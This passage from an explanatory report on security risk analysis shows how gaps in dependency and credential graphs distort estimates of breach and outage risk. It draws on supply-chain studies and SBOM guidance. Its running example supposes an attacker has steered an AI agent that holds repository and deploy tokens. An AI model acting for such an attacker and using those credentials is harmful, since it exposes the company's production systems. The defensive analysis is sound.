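| Cut agent → repository token | 8 | 8 |
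| Cut repository token → build system | 13 | 13 |
| Cut agent → deploy token | 11 | 23 |
| Cut deploy token → production database | 11 | 11 |

A company that mainly feared losing the database might have cut off the agent's access to the deploy token. In the recorded graph, that removes the only route to the database. In reality, the attacker can still reach it through the build system with probability 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The company would believe it had eliminated the risk, but the remaining risk would be higher than the 0.08 it had estimated before the change.

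Long routes are especially easy to lose. If a graph contains each real edge with probability 0.9, and the omissions are independent, it contains all the edges of a five-step path with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

More than four in ten such paths would have at least one gap. Even at SkillDepAnalyzer's recall of 0.93 on deep graphs, only about 70% of them would be complete.

Real omissions are seldom independent of each other. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025), a study of missing data on criminal and terrorist networks, shows that different ways of collecting data leave out different kinds of connection and so distort the analysis differently. Syft's treatment of the JavaScript project is a software example, because it could capture every path that runs only through production packages but would miss every path through a development package. An average of 90% could therefore hide the absence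 of all paths through the build system.

Studies of financial networks also found that missing links can make risks look too small. *Journey Through the World of Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2025) describes an analysis of the Bank for International Settlements' data on lending between countries, which has gaps because some countries don't report. When researchers added links to stand in for the missing ones, simulated financial contagion grew, and it grew most when the added links joined countries with few connections. *Network and Risk Analysis of Surety Bonds* (2025) covers construction contractors whose work a third party guarantees, and found that a model that ignored the links between contractors gave a lower expected loss than one that included them.

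### Missing requirements and backups

An estimate can also be too high because the graph leaves out something the attacker needs, such as a signing key that every release requires. If an attacker who has the deploy token also gets the key in a quarter of cases, the true database risk is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, but a graph without the key gives 0.08.

Missing backups have the same effect on estimates of outages. Suppose the deployment tool can get its tokens from either of two issuers, services that create short-lived tokens on request. Each issuer fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Both also rely on one identity provider, which confirms who is requesting a token and fails with probability 0.05.

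| What the inventory lists | Estimated chance that no tokens are available |
|---|---|
| One issuer | 0.1 |
| Both issuers | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Both issuers and the identity provider | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 |

The last row shows the true risk. An inventory with one issuer overstates it by about 70%, and one with both issuers understates it almost sixfold. Adding the second issuer therefore makes the estimate less accurate, even though the inventory is more complete.

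The second issuer makes an outage less likely but theft more likely. If an attacker has a 0.1 chance of stealing a usable token from each issuer, the chance of getting one from either is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. An inventory that lists only one issuer gives 0.1. Omitting the second issuer therefore overstates the risk of an outage and understates the risk of theft, so the company can't correct both estimates with a single safety margin.

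### How partial networks mislead

An economic study shows both kinds of error in one network. In *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) used public statistics to model which American firms buy from which. The model has 6.46 million firms and 340 million links. They then simulated the failure of individual firms and measured how much total US output fell.

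Many real datasets record only a firm's main suppliers. To imitate this, the researchers deleted every link worth less than 1% of the buyer's spending. For the 0.1% of firms whose failure did the most harm, the average estimated loss rose from 0.092% to 0.17% of national output, a factor of about 1.8. Buyers could have fallen back on the small suppliers, so deleting them made the large suppliers look harder to replace than they were.

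But across six countries, the same deletion also removed 88% to 99% of the indirect links from a firm to its customers' customers. The thinned network was missing most of the routes by which trouble could spread, yet it gave a larger estimated loss because the missing alternatives had a greater effect.

That balance depends on the model's assumptions. In the main simulations, each link had only a 1% chance of being essential, so buyers could replace most of what they lost. In the Bank for International Settlements analysis, each added link exposed a country to another country's losses. Bhattathiripad and Veetil recommend treating a risk estimate from a partial network as an upper bound. That is reasonable for their simulations of failing suppliers, but it would be dangerous for stolen credentials because an extra token usually gives the attacker another route.

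Rarely used edges to credentials should stay in the graph, because a token that the company uses once a year may give access to the production database just as well as one it uses every hour.

A company might instead start from the systems it cares about most and trace what each relies on. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in 1,620 artificial networks in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*. They picked some of the final outcomes, such as finished products, and worked backwards through everything each one required. On average, tracing 7.24% of the outcomes revealed 90% of the network's origins, the components that rely on nothing else. They had to trace 87.7% of the outcomes to get a stable ranking of the connections by how many origin-outcome pairs each connection joined.

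The gap arises because tracing backwards from one product finds everything that product needs, but not the other products that need the same things. If the company traces its billing service, it may discover that the service relies on the deploy token. It won't learn that 30 other services rely on it too, so it can't tell how important the token is overall.

The 7.24% is also too optimistic as a target for real software. The researchers traced 283 of the 1,416 final packages (20%) in Bioconductor, a collection of software for biology, and found only 48 of the 91 origins.

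An engineer who checks only the edges already in the company's graph could find nearly all of them correct and still misjudge the risk. Niu and colleagues found a similar problem in a network of academic citations, where they traced half of the 50 papers they had chosen as outcomes. Among the connections this revealed, the ranking agreed closely with the true one, with a median correlation of 0.912, but the correlation fell to 0.293 when they included the connections that the tracing had missed.

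### Marking what nobody knows

A missing connection in a graph can mean that someone looked for one and found none, or that nobody looked. *The Minimum Elements for an SBOM*, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2021, addresses this by requiring authors of software bills of materials (SBOMs) to identify "known unknowns", distinguishing components that have no further dependencies from those whose dependencies nobody has established. Readers should assume the list is incomplete unless its author says otherwise.

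The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from other countries replaced this guidance in July 2026. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), an SBOM author who leaves out required information should state whether it is unknown or withheld. A company that buys software can ask the supplier for withheld information, but it has to investigate unknown information itself or accept the uncertainty.

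In another respect, CISA's new guidance is less cautious than NTIA's. CISA says that if an inventory doesn't list a component, the recipient should be able to conclude that a flaw in that component doesn't affect them. NTIA warned that proving a component's absence takes a complete or nearly complete graph, and CISA's new rule on unknown information doesn't repeat NTIA's default assumption of incompleteness. The older default seems safer, given how many JavaScript packages Syft and Trivy left out. CISA's guidance doesn't cover how to verify that an inventory is complete, though it suggests looking for unlisted components with tools that analyse the finished program.

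The company could apply the same practice to credentials. Its graph would mark the edge from the build system to the deploy token "unknown" until someone had checked, and then "present" or "absent" with the date of the check. The date matters because an engineer could add the token the next day. For skills, Jia and colleagues recommend a record like a lockfile that lists the version and source of every dependency, and Bhardwaj's SkillFortify generates one. Such a record helps the company notice when a skill gains a new dependency.

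### Ranges and weights

Once the company has marked an edge as unknown, it can include that uncertainty in the estimate. Let *q* be the probability that the build system holds the deploy token. If it does, an attacker there gets the token with probability 0.5, as before. Then

P(database) = 0.8 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15*q*] = 0.08 + 0.108*q*,

expected loss = 19 + 10.8*q*.

If the company has no idea whether the token is there, it can report the full range, from 0.08 to 0.188 for the database and from 19 to 29.8 for the expected loss. If it thinks the chances are even, *q* = 0.5 gives 0.134 and 24.4. These weighted figures are useful for comparing many risks at once, but they don't match either possible state of the build system. A manager who saw only 0.134 wouldn't know that an engineer could get a better number by checking one configuration page.

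The range grows when other inputs are uncertain too. The 0.5 chance of getting the token from the build system was a guess, and so was the 0.8 chance that the token opens the database. If both could be anything from 0 to 1, the database risk lies between 0 and

1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.3) = 0.37.

The expected loss then lies between 11 and 48. This range is too wide to support many conclusions, but it reflects the company's uncertainty better than the single figure of 19. It also shows that the two settings the company doesn't know affect the estimate more than the second decimal place of any probability does.

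For outages, the company may know the connections but not which of them are replaceable. Niu and colleagues give limits for this case. If one connection fails, then

(outcomes that have no other route) / (all outcomes) ≤ loss ≤ (outcomes that the connection leads to) / (all outcomes).

Suppose the company runs 20 services, ten of them rely on a token issuer through some chain of dependencies, and three of those ten have no alternative. Losing the issuer would stop between three and ten services, or 15% to 50% of the total. The lower limit assumes that a service needs only one surviving route, and the upper limit assumes that it needs every input.

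Choosing one failure rule instead of giving both limits can be badly misleading. Niu and colleagues tested different rules on a map of the Rio Grande river system. When a point failed after losing exactly half of its inputs, the average loss was 96.8% of the upper limit. When it had to lose slightly more than half, the average loss fell to 0.09%. The jump is probably due to the many points on a river that have two inputs. Many companies also duplicate their systems, so their estimates could jump in the same way.

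These limits cover only the uncertainties someone has written down. An unsuspected connection has no *q*, so it doesn't widen the range. The company can roughly estimate how many such connections exist by comparing two independent lists. Suppose code analysis finds 90 connections, the traces show 80, and 72 are on both lists. The code analysis caught 72 of the 80 connections in the traces, or 90%, so the true total is about 90 / 0.9 = 100. The two lists together contain 98, which leaves about two that neither method found.

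This calculation assumes that an edge missing from one list is no more likely than any other edge to be missing from the second. Rare routes to powerful tools tend to violate that assumption, so there are probably more than two hidden edges, and they may be more dangerous than average.

### Which missing fact to check first

Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulations suggest that the number of connections a component has is a weak guide for an engineer deciding where to start. When they predicted the damage from a firm's failure using only its number of customers, the typical error was 70% of the spread in the actual losses, even when buyers could easily find replacements.

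It is better to ask which answer could change a decision. Suppose the company can cut the agent off from either the repository token or the deploy token, but not both. It doesn't know whether the deploy token opens the production database or whether the build system holds a copy of the token. If the copy exists, an attacker in the build system has a 0.5 chance of getting it. Each result in the table gives the expected loss, then the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, both assuming the attacker has already steered the agent.

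| Token opens the database? | Build system holds a copy? | Cut repository token | Cut deploy token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | 0; 0 | 11; 30 |
| Yes | No | 10; 100 | 11; 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 10; 100 | 26; 130 |

If the company cares only about expected loss, cutting the repository token is better in every row. Neither fact would change the choice, so the company can cut it without waiting for an investigation.

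A company that wants to avoid the worst outcomes needs to investigate. Cutting the deploy token better serves that purpose only in the middle row, where the token gives access to the database and the build system has no copy.

Uncertainty about what the token opens affects the estimate more than uncertainty about the build system. With *q* = 0.5 and no cuts, the expected loss is 11 if the token can't open the database and 27.75 if it can, a difference of 16.75. The question about the build system makes a difference of 10.8. An analyst who ranked the unknowns by their effect on expected loss would therefore check the token's permissions first.

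For this decision, the build system is the better thing to check first. If it holds a copy, cutting the repository token is the right choice whatever the token opens, and the company doesn't need the second check. At even odds, this check has a 50% chance of settling the decision. Checking the token's permissions first would settle it only if the token couldn't open the database, which has a 20% chance under the company's estimate of 0.8. The order would change if one check took much longer than the other, or if the engineer already had good reason to believe the build system was clean.
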